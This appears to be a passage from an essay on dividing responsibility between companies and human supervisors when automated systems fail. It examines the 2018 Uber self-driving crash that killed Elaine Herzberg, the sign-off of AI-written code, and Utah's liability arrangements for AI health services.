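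The death of Elaine Herzberg is a hard test of this idea. On 18 March 2018, an Uber test car hit Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car was driving itself, and its safety operator was supposed to watch the road and take over if necessary. The US National Transportation Safety Board concluded that the operator had been looking at a phone and that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or reduce its severity.

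The operator therefore had real control, with a steering wheel, a brake and a view of the road. That doesn't fit the simplest version of Elish's account. But the investigation also found that Uber had made the role harder to perform. The car's sensors detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact, but the software kept reclassifying her and failed to predict her path. It warned the operator only 0.2 seconds before the impact, too late to react. Uber had also disabled the car's factory-fitted emergency braking during automated driving and cut the number of operators in each car from two to one.

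Uber recorded its operators on camera and could have checked whether they were paying attention, but managers rarely looked at the recordings. The Board named the operator's distraction as the probable cause and listed Uber's poor risk assessment, weak supervision of operators and failure to address complacency as contributing factors. Prosecutors found no basis for charging Uber, but the operator pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years' probation.

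Elish's account thus describes the legal outcome better than the operator's control. Looking at a phone while supervising a moving car was a serious failure, and blaming only Uber would be wrong. But people predictably lose attention when they watch a mostly reliable system alone for hours. Uber chose that role for its operators and was in the best position to change it.

Software companies could divide blame the same way. Seemann imagines a judge telling a programmer who had signed off on AI-written code, "I can't send an LLM to prison, but I *can* sentence you." That programmer might have had no realistic chance of reading the code. A company that requires such signatures should at least know how often its reviewers catch serious faults, and should not treat a signature as proof that the reviewer could have caught a particular fault.

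The Utah Department of Commerce's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026) puts more of the responsibility on the company by making Nolla fully responsible for monitoring the service and forbidding it from disclaiming liability for physical, medical or legal harm from the AI's outputs. The law is less settled for Doctronic. In Marketplace's *Utah is experimenting with a new role for AI* (2026), health-law professor Michelle Mello says courts have not yet decided whether an AI company bears the responsibility that a doctor who signs a prescription normally would.
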